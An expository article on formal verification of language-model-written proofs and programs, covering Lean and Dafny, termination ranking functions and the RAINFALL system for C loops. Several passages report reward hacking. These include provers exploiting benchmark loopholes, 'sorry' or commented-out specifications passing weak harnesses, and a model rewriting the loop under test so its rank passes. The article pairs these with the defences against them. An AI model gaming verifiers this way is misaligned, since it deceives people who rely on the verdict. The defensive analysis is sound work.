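# Formal verifiers and progress measures for checking proofs and programs written by language models

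## What a formal verifier checks, and how it can be wrong

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should or that a theorem holds. A verifier is a program that applies fixed rules to accept or reject a proof, or a program together with its specification. A specification is the formal statement of what a program must do or what a theorem claims. When a verifier accepts a program, the result covers every input the specification allows, whereas testing covers only a sample of inputs.

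Formal verification takes expert labour. Computer scientists such as Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra began working out the logic in the 1960s, but Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, notes that published projects still often need three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, and that large ones can take years. Language models now do a good deal of this writing. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, around 45% of them came with code for Lean, a widely used verifier, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean. Most people will rely on the verifier's result instead of reading such proofs line by line, so it matters what the verifier checks.

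### The loop of proposing, checking and repairing

A language model can write plausible text that contains a false step. A verifier gives a definite answer about the exact text it receives. Most systems join the two in a loop. The model receives the specification and proposes a program or a proof, which the verifier checks. If the verifier rejects it, a script copies the error messages into the next prompt and the model tries again, until a proposal passes or the system reaches its limit on time or attempts. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs this loop in Lean on each lemma, or auxiliary theorem, that a larger proof needs.

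The feedback a verifier gives after a failure matters a lot. An error message may contain a concrete input on which the program fails, a list of what remains to be proved, or little more than a line number. Tan kept the model fixed and changed only the system around it. On a pilot set of Lean tasks, plain repair from error messages solved 46.2%, while a system that also split tasks into smaller goals and revised failed proofs solved 69.2%.

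A model can attempt a proof many times without harm if the verifier is sound and the specification is right, because a correct proof found on the thousandth attempt is as good as one found on the first. If either is flawed, each attempt is another chance to pass because of the flaw. Training makes this worse when the verifier's verdict is the reward. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of defects in Lean benchmarks, warns that provers will exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

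### Two designs and one small claim

A specification for a function that returns the larger of two integers must state that, for all integers x and y, the result is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The last condition is easy to forget. Without it, a function that returns |x| + |y| would also pass, even though it returns 5 for 2 and 3.

Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in. It receives the program with the specification written into it, here in the two lines that begin with "ensures":

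```
method Larger(x: int, y: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= x && r >= y
  ensures r == x || r == y
{
  r := y;
  if x > y { r := x; }
}
```

From this text Dafny generates a verification condition, a formula whose truth implies that the program meets its specification. For this method the formula amounts to two cases:

- if x > y, then x ≥ x, x ≥ y, and x equals x or y;
- if x ≤ y, then y ≥ x, y ≥ y, and y equals x or y.

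Dafny passes the formula to an SMT solver (usually Z3), an automatic prover for logical formulas with arithmetic and other theories. The solver looks for values of x and y that make the formula false, and if it can show that none exist, Dafny reports the method as verified. If we reverse the comparison so that the method picks x when x < y, the inputs 0 and 1 give 0, and Dafny reports that it could not prove the first "ensures" line.

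Lean belongs to a different family, the proof assistants: systems in which people or models build proofs interactively and the machine checks them down to basic rules of logic. Lean receives a definition, a theorem about it, and a proof:

```
def larger (x y : Int) : Int := if x > y then x else y

theorem larger_spec (x y : Int) :
    larger x y ≥ x ∧ larger x y ≥ y ∧
    (larger x y = x ∨ larger x y = y) := by
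  unfold larger
  split
  · omega
  · omega
```

The lines after "by" are tactics, commands that prove a goal or replace it with simpler ones. "unfold" replaces the name of the function with its definition, "split" makes one goal for x > y and another for the opposite case, and "omega", a tactic for integer arithmetic, proves each. Together the tactics produce a proof term, the complete formal proof. The kernel, a small part of Lean that its soundness depends on, then checks that term. If the comparison were reversed, "omega" would fail, and Lean would return an error with the unproved goal.

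The kernel does not depend on the tactics being correct. If a bug in "omega" produced a bad proof term, the kernel should reject it, and an independent checker can check the same term again. Dafny produces no proof term to recheck, so anyone who accepts its result is trusting the translation into formulas and the solver. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025) describes proving in Dafny as guiding the solver's search by adding hints where it gets stuck, such as intermediate facts for it to prove first.

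In return, Dafny proofs can be much shorter. One problem from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 never share a factor greater than 1. Bakšys and colleagues gave Dafny the statement with an empty proof, and Dafny accepted it. A Lean proof by the AI system Seed-Prover writes out the steps of Euclid's algorithm, rewriting 21n + 4 as (7n + 1) + (14n + 3), then 14n + 3 as 1 + 2(7n + 1), and justifying each step.

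The contrast is less stark than it looks from this example. Of 244 test problems, Dafny verified 95 with empty proofs, and the strongest comparable automatic tactic in Lean solved 79. Dafny also had help from a file of 81 mathematical definitions whose properties it assumes without proof.

### Proving that a computation ends

A program that never returns a wrong answer might still run forever. To rule this out, a verifier needs an argument that the program stops. For example, suppose a loop subtracts 1 from a natural number n while n is greater than 0. If n starts at 3, it takes the values 3, 2, 1, 0, and then the loop stops. The loop stops for any starting value because n decreases on every pass, and a natural number cannot decrease forever. This argument also shows that the number of passes is at most the starting value of n.

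The argument works because "less than" on the natural numbers is a well-founded order, which means it has no infinite descending chain. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent definition, that every non-empty set has a minimal element. A ranking function f assigns each program state a value in such an order, called its rank. Every step must lower the rank, so if a step takes the program from state s to state s′, then f(s) > f(s′). In the countdown, f(s) is the value of n.

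If the loop instead halves its variable, and the variable holds exact fractions, then starting from 1 it produces 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The value falls on every pass and never drops below zero, yet the loop never ends. This is possible because the set of these fractions has no smallest member, so "less than" is not well-founded on the positive fractions. A fractional quantity can still yield a rank if every decrease is at least some fixed amount. For example, if each pass lowers a non-negative x by at least 1/10, then 10x rounded down is a natural number that falls by at least 1 on every pass.

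No algorithm can decide for every program whether it ends. But every deterministic program that does end has a ranking function, as Li and colleagues point out, so the difficulty is finding one and proving that it works. This suits a loop in which a model guesses a ranking function by any method and the verifier checks whether its value falls at every step. Some programs need several numbers, which the verifier compares in a fixed order or in successive phases. A ranking function written into a Dafny or Lean program is called a termination measure, and it follows the keyword "decreases" in Dafny and "termination_by" in Lean.

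### Three meanings of progress

A falling rank is progress in a strict sense, because the proof fails unless the rank falls at every step of every possible run of the program. Researchers working on language models and verifiers also use "progress" for two looser quantities, and the verifier proves nothing about either.

A progress estimate is a learned guess of how near a partial proof is to completion. *LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to predict how many steps remain in an unfinished Lean proof, so that a search program can explore the more promising attempts first. The predictions were off by 3.15 steps on average when the model was also given the tactics used so far. The estimate need not fall as the proof advances. The training examples all came from finished proofs, and the model will produce a number even for a false goal, which has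 no proof. A bad estimate can only waste time, because Lean's kernel doesn't use it to check proofs.

The other measure is the number of stages passed in a repair loop. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages: generating code, compiling it, finding loop invariants, and solving the resulting formulas. A loop invariant is a condition that holds before a loop starts and after every pass through it. If each attempt completes the current stage with probability δ, the whole process takes 4/δ attempts on average, or eight when δ is one half. This is a theorem about an idealised loop. If the model cannot do the task at all, δ is zero and the number of stages passed does not increase.

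All three numbers can apply to the same task. The countdown program's rank goes 3, 2, 1, 0 before it halts, while the model trying to verify it may stay at the invariant stage for a hundred attempts, with an estimate of two steps remaining.

### How a verdict can mislead

A wrong acceptance, which logicians call a soundness error, occurs when the verifier accepts something that does not follow by its own logic. Dafny would make this error if it accepted the version of Larger with the comparison reversed. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns whole numbers, because it skipped a necessary check. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the fault to the kernel's code, not to the logic it implements. Even one such error is serious, because anyone who can prove a contradiction in Lean can prove every statement.

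A verifier can also wrongly reject something, meaning that it fails to accept something correct. This is called a completeness error, and it is common in Dafny. Tan gives the example of a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, with a specification that the result is n(n + 1)/2. The program and specification are both correct, but Dafny also needs an invariant that gives the partial sum after each pass. The solver's methods are also sensitive to phrasing, so rewording a formula can change the outcome even when its meaning stays the same. In Lean, the usual failure is that a tactic finds no proof, which is only weak evidence that none exists.

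A verifier can run out of time or memory before it accepts or rejects a proof. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs about low-level code, therefore records a timeout separately from a failed proof. The Xena post reports running out of memory while compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The same code compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

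Wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are the only errors that are strictly the verifier's own. The others arise around it.

When the statement is wrong, the verifier's verdict is right, but the formal statement does not express what its author meant. Larger without its second "ensures" line is one example. Xena gives another, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 refutes it. That mistake would be noticed quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, and such mistakes may not be rare. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of verified programming in Lean, and found arguably erroneous specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. No verifier can detect the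 mismatch by itself, because the author's intention is not part of its input.

Other faults lie elsewhere in the trusted base, which is all the software and hardware that must work for the verdict to be reliable. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use when they run. Tests of a verified compression library exposed the bug. The library's proofs were still valid, but they assumed the runtime was correct. This category can overlap with wrong acceptances, because a compiler or memory fault underneath the verifier could also cause one.

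The last possible source of error is the harness, the scripts around a verifier that decide whether a submission passes. In Lean, the keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. A file that uses it still compiles, with a warning, so a script that checks only for errors will accept the incomplete proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends listing the axioms behind a theorem, which reveals a "sorry" even if it is in another result that the theorem uses.

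Lean's warnings can also be unreliable. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that in versions before 4.20.0, a bug let the tactic "apply?" signal success and suppress the usual warning even though no theorem had passed the kernel's ordinary check. A submission can also tamper with the task. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a test of models that write verified programs, guards against a model opening a comment in one block of code and closing it in a later one, which would comment out the specification in between. Lean's comparator tool guards against this kind of tampering by checking that the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on match a trusted copy before it accepts the proof.

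## Ranking functions written by a language model for C loops

Conventional tools for finding a ranking function often start from a template such as ax + by + c and solve for the coefficients, so they fail on loops that need a ranking function of another form. A language model is not restricted to a fixed template. RAINFALL, a system by Li and colleagues, uses a language model to propose ranking functions for C loops and a conventional verifier to check them.

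### Turing's decreasing quantity

Alan Turing described the idea of a rank in *Checking a large routine* (1949), a talk at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge. His example computed n! using only additions, with one loop inside another. To show that the routine stops, he wanted the programmer to supply a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine halts.

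For this routine Turing suggested (n − r)ω² + (r − s)ω + k, where r and s are the counters of the two loops and k marks the position in the flowchart. Here ω is an ordinal, and the ordinals extend counting past the finite numbers. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) explains that this amounts to comparing the triples (n − r, r − s, k) from left to right, as a dictionary compares words. Turing also gave an ordinary integer for the same purpose, 2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k. In one step of the routine, n − r falls by 1 while r − s rises by 1 and k rises from 1 to 5. The integer still falls, because it loses 2⁸⁰ and gains only 2⁴⁰ + 4.

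Floyd arrived at the same idea eighteen years later in *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) and generalized it. He attached to each arrow of a flowchart a function with values in a well-ordered set, and required every command to lower the value. A claim about the whole run can then be proved by checking each command separately. Floyd also noted that positive integers are not always convenient, and used tuples in dictionary order instead.

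Verifiers still use this kind of annotation. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* redoes Turing's example for the verifier Why3 and gives the outer loop the "variant" n − r. Dafny's "decreases" and Lean's "termination_by" have the same purpose.

### A loop with no linear rank

Li and colleagues illustrate their method with this loop, in which x and y can start as any integers:

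```
while (x > 0) {
  x = x - y;
  y = y + 1;
}
```

If y starts negative, x grows at first. But y increases by 1 on every pass, and once it is positive, x falls by more each time until the loop ends.

The simplest kind of rank is a single function f. For every pass through the loop that takes the program from state s to state s′, f must satisfy f(s) ≥ 0 and f(s) > f(s′). The value may drop below zero on the last pass, since no further pass starts from the resulting state.

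No linear function meets these conditions here. Suppose f(x, y) = ax + by + c. Over one pass the value falls by

f(x, y) − f(x − y, y + 1) = ay − b,

and this must be positive for every y, because the loop can start with any y. If a is not zero, some integer y makes ay ≤ b, and from that state f does not fall. (The paper picks y = b/a, which need not be an integer, but any integer with ay ≤ b will do.) If a is zero, then b must be negative for f to fall at all. In that case f = by + c is itself negative once y is large enough, which breaks the other condition.

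A multiphase ranking function gets around this with a list of functions (f₁, …, fₖ) that take turns. On each pass some fᵢ must be active, meaning that fᵢ(s) ≥ 0 and fᵢ(s) > fᵢ(s′), while every function before it in the list is negative both before and after the pass. For this loop the pair (−y, x) works. Starting from x = 3 and y = −1, it takes these values:

| Passes completed | x | y | Rank (−y, x) | What falls on the next pass |
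|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 | (1, 3) | −y, from 1 to 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | (0, 4) | −y, from 0 to −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | (−1, 4) | x, from 4 to 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | (−2, 3) | x, from 3 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | (−3, 1) | x, from 1 to −2 |
| 5 | −2 | 4 | (−4, −2) | nothing: the loop has ended |

The same reasoning applies to all starting values. While y ≤ 0, the value −y is non-negative and falls by 1 on each pass. Once y ≥ 1, −y stays negative and x falls by at least 1 on each pass. Since the loop runs only while x > 0, x is never negative at the start of a pass.

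Turing's triple is an example of a lexicographic ranking function, which is also a list. Every component must be non-negative at the start of each pass, and the leftmost component that changes must fall. Components further to the right may then rise by any amount. Which component falls can switch back and forth many times, whereas a multiphase rank goes through its phases once. −y cannot be a component because it becomes negative, so Li and colleagues replace it with a function that equals 1 − y when y ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. From the same start, the passes begin with ranks (2, 3), (1, 4), (0, 4), (0, 3) and (0, 1).

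This example does not need a language model. In *On Multiphase-Linear Ranking Functions*, Ben-Amram and Genaim (2017) studied loops with a single path through the body and only linear conditions and updates. They define a multiphase rank slightly more strictly, requiring the earlier components to keep falling after they turn negative, as −y does. For these loops, they gave an algorithm that finds a multiphase rank made of linear functions, up to a chosen number of phases, whenever one exists. They also proved that the number of passes is then at most proportional to the size of the starting values, even if some variables grow much faster. For instance, if x starts at 1 and y at −10, x climbs to 56, but the loop ends after 22 passes. A model is more useful for loops that branch or multiply variables together, which these results do not cover.

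### Filling in the slots

RAINFALL does not ask the model for a formula on its own. It inserts four markers into the C program, and the model replaces each one with code. The prompt explains lexicographic and multiphase ranks in plain English and includes some completed examples. For the loop above, a correct answer looks roughly like this:

```
int old1, old2;                  // slot 1: declare the ranks
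int new1 = -y, new2 = x;
while (x > 0) {
  old1 = new1; old2 = new2;      // slot 2: save the old rank
  x = x - y;
  y = y + 1;
  new1 = -y; new2 = x;           // slot 3: compute the new rank
  // slot 4: assertions
  //@ assert (old1 >= 0 && old1 > new1) || (old1 < 0 && new1 < 0 && old2 >= 0 && old2 > new2);
  //@ assert new2 >= 0 || !(x > 0);
}
```

An assertion is a condition that must hold whenever the program reaches it. The longer assertion here is the definition of a two-phase rank in C. The other requires the loop to have finished if the x component has become negative.

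After this rewriting, the verifier has to check assertions instead of proving termination directly. A false assertion shows up in a finite run, but nontermination generally does not, because a program that has not yet repeated a state might still stop one step later. Many existing tools, called safety verifiers, can prove that assertions never fail. RAINFALL uses one of them, UAutomizer, so it needs no new termination prover.

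### Three checks on the model's answer

The model returns a whole program, and any part of it could be wrong. RAINFALL therefore runs three checks in order and sends the answer back to the model at the first failure.

RAINFALL first checks that the original code is unchanged. In one answer to the example, the model had replaced x = x − y with x = x − 1 and proposed the rank x. That rank is valid for the altered loop, so both later checks would have passed it. RAINFALL catches such changes by removing the inserted code and comparing the syntax tree of what remains with that of the original. It also rejects inserted expressions with side effects. The assignment new1 = x--, for example, would lower x while appearing only to record it.

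Next, RAINFALL checks that all the required assertions are present by comparing them with a fixed pattern for each of the three kinds of rank. Another answer used the correct rank (−y, x) but left out the condition old2 > new2, so the assertions did not require x to fall in the second phase. Every assertion was true, but together they did not prove termination. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a loop that adds y to x when y is positive and subtracts it otherwise. Starting from x = 3 and y = 1, the loop runs forever, with x becoming 4, 6, 9 and so on, yet the incomplete assertions hold on every pass. RAINFALL also checks that the code computes the rank with the same expressions before the loop and inside it.

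Finally, UAutomizer checks whether the assertions are true. A third answer had every required assertion but used the rank (−y, x − 2). UAutomizer found a counterexample that starts at x = 1 and y = 1. One pass leads to x = 0 and y = 2, and the rank goes from (−1, −1) to (−2, −2). Both components were negative before the pass, so the longer assertion fails. Since x − 2 falls exactly when x does and never goes below −1 at the start of a pass, the rank would have worked with a lower limit of −1, but RAINFALL's pattern sets the limit at 0. Given the counterexample, the model changed x − 2 to x, and the new answer passed.

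Checking assertions can require more than arithmetic on one pass through the loop. Suppose a program sets d to 2 before a loop that subtracts d from x. The rank x falls only because d is positive, which the loop body alone does not show. The verifier needs a loop invariant, such as d = 2, to rule out states that the program never reaches. *Efficient Ranking Function-Based Termination Analysis via Bidirectional Decompositional Search* gives this as the reason tools often have to find ranks and invariants together. In RAINFALL, the model supplies the rank and UAutomizer has to find any invariants, so a correct rank can fail because UAutomizer runs out of time.

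### How many loops it proved

Li and colleagues tested RAINFALL on 358 C programs known to terminate, from two public collections of 170 and 188. The collections overlap, so the total counts some programs twice. They allowed at most six queries per program to the language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 60 seconds for each run of the safety verifier. RAINFALL proved termination for 333 programs, or 93%.

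| Tool | Approach | Of 170 | Of 188 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAINFALL | model fills slots, verifier checks | 161 | 172 | 333 |
| RAINFALL without slots | model gives a formula, verifier checks | 158 | 168 | 326 |
| LOOPY | model guesses ranks and invariants | 150 | 164 | 314 |
| PROTON 2.1 | bounded search plus a small tuned model | 148 | 163 | 311 |
| UAutomizer | symbolic | 116 | 167 | 283 |
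| AProVE | symbolic | 123 | 159 | 282 |
| FreqTerm | tries candidate ranks in turn | 80 | 75 | 155 |

Two more tools, ddlTerm and LIFT, each solved 140 of the 170 programs they could run on. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* describes LIFT, which also uses a language model but looks for a limit on the number of passes instead of a rank. LIFT's developers had argued that ranks are too fragile a target for models because a small mistake ruins the proof. RAINFALL's results count against that view, at least on programs of this size.

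The comparison with UAutomizer is particularly useful because RAINFALL uses the same tool for its final check. UAutomizer alone proved termination for 283 programs, while RAINFALL, which has a model suggest the ranking function, proved it for 333. Nearly all of this gain came from the collection of 170 programs, and RAINFALL proved only five more than UAutomizer on the other collection.

*Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) describes LOOPY, which was built around GPT-4 and the verifier Frama-C. LOOPY proved termination for 181 of 281 loops, compared with 236 for UAutomizer. With a prompt that described only a general ranking function, it solved 133. Adding a description of lexicographic ranks raised this to 170, and adding one of multiphase ranks raised it to 181. The collection of 188 is the same set without duplicates. LOOPY now comes within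 three programs of UAutomizer on it, which shows how quickly the models have improved. Unlike RAINFALL, LOOPY starts over after a failure and does not tell the model what went wrong.

PROTON won the termination category of the 2026 software verification competition, SV-COMP, but some of its 311 successes on the study's 358 programs may be correct answers without proofs. Metta, Karmarkar and colleagues (2024), in *PROTON*, describe an earlier version that first looks for evidence that a program runs forever. If it finds none, it applies a termination check that they call "high confidence, but unsound". *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), a paper on how well models reason about termination, describes the 2025 entry in similar terms. Version 2.1 builds on this tool and adds a small language model, which solved only 15 of the 358 programs, all of which the rest of PROTON could also solve.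 The highest figure in the study is the 346 programs that RAINFALL and PROTON solved between them. RAINFALL proved 333 of these, but only PROTON solved the other 13, so those answers may also lack proofs.

### What made the difference

With RAINFALL, the model's first answer passed all three checks for 302 of the 358 programs, so most successes needed no repair. The remaining five queries added 31 programs. The version without slots solved more programs with its first query, 312, but gained fewer from later attempts.

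Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each variant on the collection of 170 programs. With a single query, dropping the completed examples from the prompt lowered the count from 145 to 140. Telling the model that its answer had failed, but not why, lowered the final count from 161 to 155. Giving the reason but asking for a new answer instead of a repair lowered it to 159. They report only one count for each variant, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a gap of two programs might be chance.

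The checks rejected 24 answers for these 170 programs: three for altered code, 16 for missing or incomplete parts and five for false assertions. Missing conditions were the most common fault, and a safety verifier alone would not have detected them.

Changing the model mattered more than most of these design choices. On the same 170 programs, GPT 5.5 solved 163, DeepSeek 161, Claude Opus 4.7 160 and MiniMax 2.7 156. Qwen-Plus 3.6 solved only 138, fewer than LOOPY, PROTON, ddlTerm or LIFT. The cost per program varied more widely, from 1.5 cents with DeepSeek to about 29 cents with Claude Opus. A weaker model produces fewer valid proofs, but the checks, if sound, still reject any false ones.

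RAINFALL with DeepSeek left nine of the 170 programs unproved, partly because of the verifier's limits. In at least three cases the model had found a valid rank, which UAutomizer confirmed when given 600 seconds instead of 60. For three others, DeepSeek proposed piecewise ranks over large ranges of integers, which UAutomizer could not verify even in the longer time. GPT found ranks for the same three programs that UAutomizer could verify within a minute. So it helps if a model chooses a rank that is easy to check as well as correct.

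Some of the programs that defeated the conventional tools needed only simple ranks. AProVE, ddlTerm, FreqTerm and UAutomizer all failed on one program for which RAINFALL found the linear rank N − x + 4 − 4z. Two timed out, one found no candidate and one ran out of memory. Another program needed the three-phase rank (z + 1, y, x + 1). AProVE timed out on this program, even though Lommen and Giesl describe the tool as using multiphase linear ranks.

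### Limits of the test

Both collections come from public competition material, so the models may have seen the programs, and perhaps their ranks, in training. Li and colleagues reply that they know of no public benchmark containing the code that fills their slots, and that DeepSeek "alone" solved only 140 of the 170 programs. But that figure comes from a single query with the slots and checks still in place, so it does not show whether the model remembered the answers or worked them out. They also suggest contamination as a possible reason the version without slots did better at first.

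The programs are also small. RAINFALL handles a single while loop, and its developers leave nested loops for future work, although methods exist for splitting such programs into single loops. RAINFALL could not handle Turing's factorial routine as written, because it has two nested loops. For comparison, SV-COMP 2025 used 33,353 verification tasks for C programs, covering six kinds of property (Beyer and Strejček, 2025, *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*).

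One of those properties is the absence of integer overflow, which Li and colleagues set aside in their example. The proof for (−y, x) treats x and y as mathematical integers, but an int in C usually has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If the example starts from x = 1 and y = −65,536, x exceeds that limit while it is still growing. The C standard does not define what happens then, so the proof covers a run only if another check has ruled out overflow.

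A more basic limit is that every program in the test terminates, so a tool that always answered "terminates" would score 358 out of 358. RAINFALL does not do that, but the test cannot show how it would behave on a loop that runs forever.

There is a specific reason to want such a test. In C, the statement "continue" skips the rest of the loop body and begins the next pass. RAINFALL replaces it with a jump to a label at the end of the body, and the paper places the assertions before that label. Read literally, this means that a pass that takes the jump also skips the assertions. Consider this loop, starting from x = 7:

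```
while (x > 0) {
  if (x == 5) continue;
  x = x - 1;
}
```

It gets stuck at 5 forever, yet the rank x satisfies every assertion the program reaches. The paper may describe the order incorrectly even though the software implements it correctly. A benchmark with endless loops that contain "continue" would help settle this.

### What "unknown" means

RAINFALL answers either "Terminate" or "Unknown". "Unknown" may mean that the loop runs forever, that the model found no suitable rank, or that it found one but the verifier ran out of time.

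More time or a better model can settle many of these cases, but no tool can settle all of them. Suppose a program H could always tell correctly whether any given program ends. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, loops forever if H outputs "ends", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. The result goes back to Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Strictly, it concerns programs with unlimited memory. A C program with two 32-bit variables has a finite number of states, but 2⁶⁴ is far too many to check one by one.

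Restricting the question can make it decidable. Ben-Amram and Genaim's algorithm decides whether a simple linear loop has a multiphase linear rank with a given number of phases. If the answer is "no", the loop may still terminate. For instance, the example loop always terminates, but the algorithm would correctly answer "no" for it with the number of phases set to one.

To show that a loop runs forever, PROTON looks for a state at the start of a pass that the program can return to later. Metta and colleagues describe a loop that runs while i < 10 and adds 1 to i unless i equals 3. Once i is 3, it stays 3, and this repeated state proves that the loop never ends. The method misses loops whose values keep growing, because they never return to an earlier state. The 2024 version also searched only the first 1,000 passes. When it found no repeated state and its termination check failed, PROTON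 too reported "unknown".

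## A Dafny program checked with a termination measure

RAINFALL had to rewrite a C program before a verifier could check its rank. In Dafny, the programmer or the model writes the rank beside the loop, and the verifier checks it along with the rest of the specification. Amazon Web Services rewrote its authorization engine in Dafny and verified it. According to Bakšys and colleagues, the engine runs a billion times per second.

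### From source to verdict

Binary search looks for a number in a sorted array. It compares the number with the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats:

```
method BinarySearch(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (r: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures 0 <= r ==> r < a.Length && a[r] == key
  ensures r < 0 ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] != key
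{
  var lo, hi := 0, a.Length;
  while lo < hi
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && !(lo <= k < hi)
                ==> a[k] != key
    decreases hi - lo
  {
    var mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
    if a[mid] < key { lo := mid + 1; }
    else if key < a[mid] { hi := mid; }
    else { return mid; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The "requires" line is a precondition, which every caller must meet. It states that the array is sorted. The "ensures" lines are postconditions, which must hold when the method returns. They state that if r is 0 or more, it is a position where key occurs, and if r is negative, key does not occur in the array.

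The variables lo and hi mark the part of the array still to search, from position lo up to but not including hi. One invariant is that both stay within the array, and the other is that key does not occur outside the part still to search. The measure hi − lo is the number of elements left to search.

Dafny translates all of this into Boogie, an intermediate language for verification, and Boogie's tool generates the verification conditions. It works backwards through the code to find the weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true before the code runs for it to end with the required property true. For an assignment, the tool substitutes the assigned expression for the variable, so if x > 5 must hold after x := x + 1, then x + 1 > 5 must hold before it.

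A loop can run any number of times, so no tool can work backwards through every pass. Dafny instead checks a single pass that starts from any state satisfying the invariants. For binary search this comes down to six claims:

- Both invariants hold at the start, when lo is 0 and hi is the length of the array.
- The position mid lies inside the array, so reading a[mid] is safe.
- If the loop continues, both invariants hold again at the end of the pass.
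- If the loop continues, hi − lo has fallen.
- If the method returns mid, then a[mid] equals key.
- If the loop ends normally, lo equals hi, so the whole array lies outside the part still to search and −1 is the right answer.

The third claim depends on the precondition. When a[mid] is less than key, every element before mid is also less than key, but only because the array is sorted. For the fourth claim, the branch that raises lo gives this formula:

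If 0 ≤ lo < hi ≤ a.Length and mid = ⌊(lo + hi)/2⌋, then 0 ≤ hi − lo and hi − (mid + 1) < hi − lo.

Z3 searches for values that make the formula false. Such values would have to satisfy mid + 1 ≤ lo, but mid is the midpoint between lo and a larger number, rounded down, so it is never less than lo. Z3 therefore reports that the negated formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no values make it true. Once Z3 returns this result for all the conditions, Dafny reports the method as verified.

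### One wrong assignment

Suppose a model writes `lo := mid` instead of `lo := mid + 1`. The measure now falls only if `mid` is greater than `lo`. If `lo` is 3 and `hi` is 4, then `mid` is 3, because 3.5 rounds down. The assignment leaves `lo` at 3 and the measure at 1, so Dafny rejects the method and reports that the measure might not decrease.

Z3 considers every state that satisfies the invariants, including states that no run ever reaches, so a counterexample does not always reveal a real bug. This one does. Here is what happens when the two versions search the array [1, 3, 5, 7] for 8:

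| Passes completed | Correct version: lo, hi | Rank | Broken version: lo, hi | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4 | 4 | 0, 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3, 4 | 1 | 2, 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4, 4 | 0 | 3, 4 | 1 |
| 3 | finished | | 3, 4 | 1 |
| 4 | finished | | 3, 4 | 1 |

Ordinary tests could easily miss this. The broken version finds every number that is in the array, and it hangs only when the number is absent and larger than the smallest element. It still satisfies both invariants and both postconditions, so only the termination check fails.

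### What "decreases" requires

According to Dafny's reference manual, a termination measure must decrease and have a lower bound. For integers, a step from X to x counts as a decrease if x < X and X ≥ 0. RAINFALL uses the same rule for a single ranking function.

The programmer can often leave the measure out. For a loop that runs while i < n, Dafny tries n − i by default. According to the manual, this works for binary search even though both ends of the search range move, so BinarySearch would verify without its "decreases" line. For a recursive method or function, the default is usually the list of its arguments in order.

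*Specifications*, a chapter of the Dafny manual, explains that the language has a built-in well-founded order for every type. For example, false is smaller than true, a set is smaller than any set that properly contains it, and an element of a sequence can be smaller than the sequence. A function that walks through a tree usually needs no annotation, because each branch is smaller than the tree that contains it.

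A measure can also be a tuple, which Dafny compares from left to right, as in Turing's proof. Dafny's tutorial uses the example of the Ackermann function, which takes two natural numbers, m and n, and has the pair (m, n) as its measure. When m is 0, the function returns n + 1. When m is positive and n is 0, it calls itself on (m − 1, 1). When both are positive, it makes an inner call on (m, n − 1) and an outer call on m − 1 and the inner result.

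The inner call keeps m the same and lowers n. The outer call lowers m, so its second argument may be any size, and for this function it can be enormous.

When methods call each other, Dafny compares the caller's tuple with that of the method it calls. Suppose A(x) calls B(x), and B(x) calls A(x − 1) unless x is 0. These calls must end, but Dafny's default guess is x for both methods, and x does not fall when A calls B. Writing "decreases x, 0" on B fixes this. Dafny adds an invisible element ⊤, larger than any value, to the end of every tuple, so A has (x, ⊤) and B has (x, 0, ⊤). The call from A to B lowers the second component, and the call back to A lowers the first. Calls that are not recursive don't need such a clause, because Dafny puts each method's position in the call graph at the front of its tuple.

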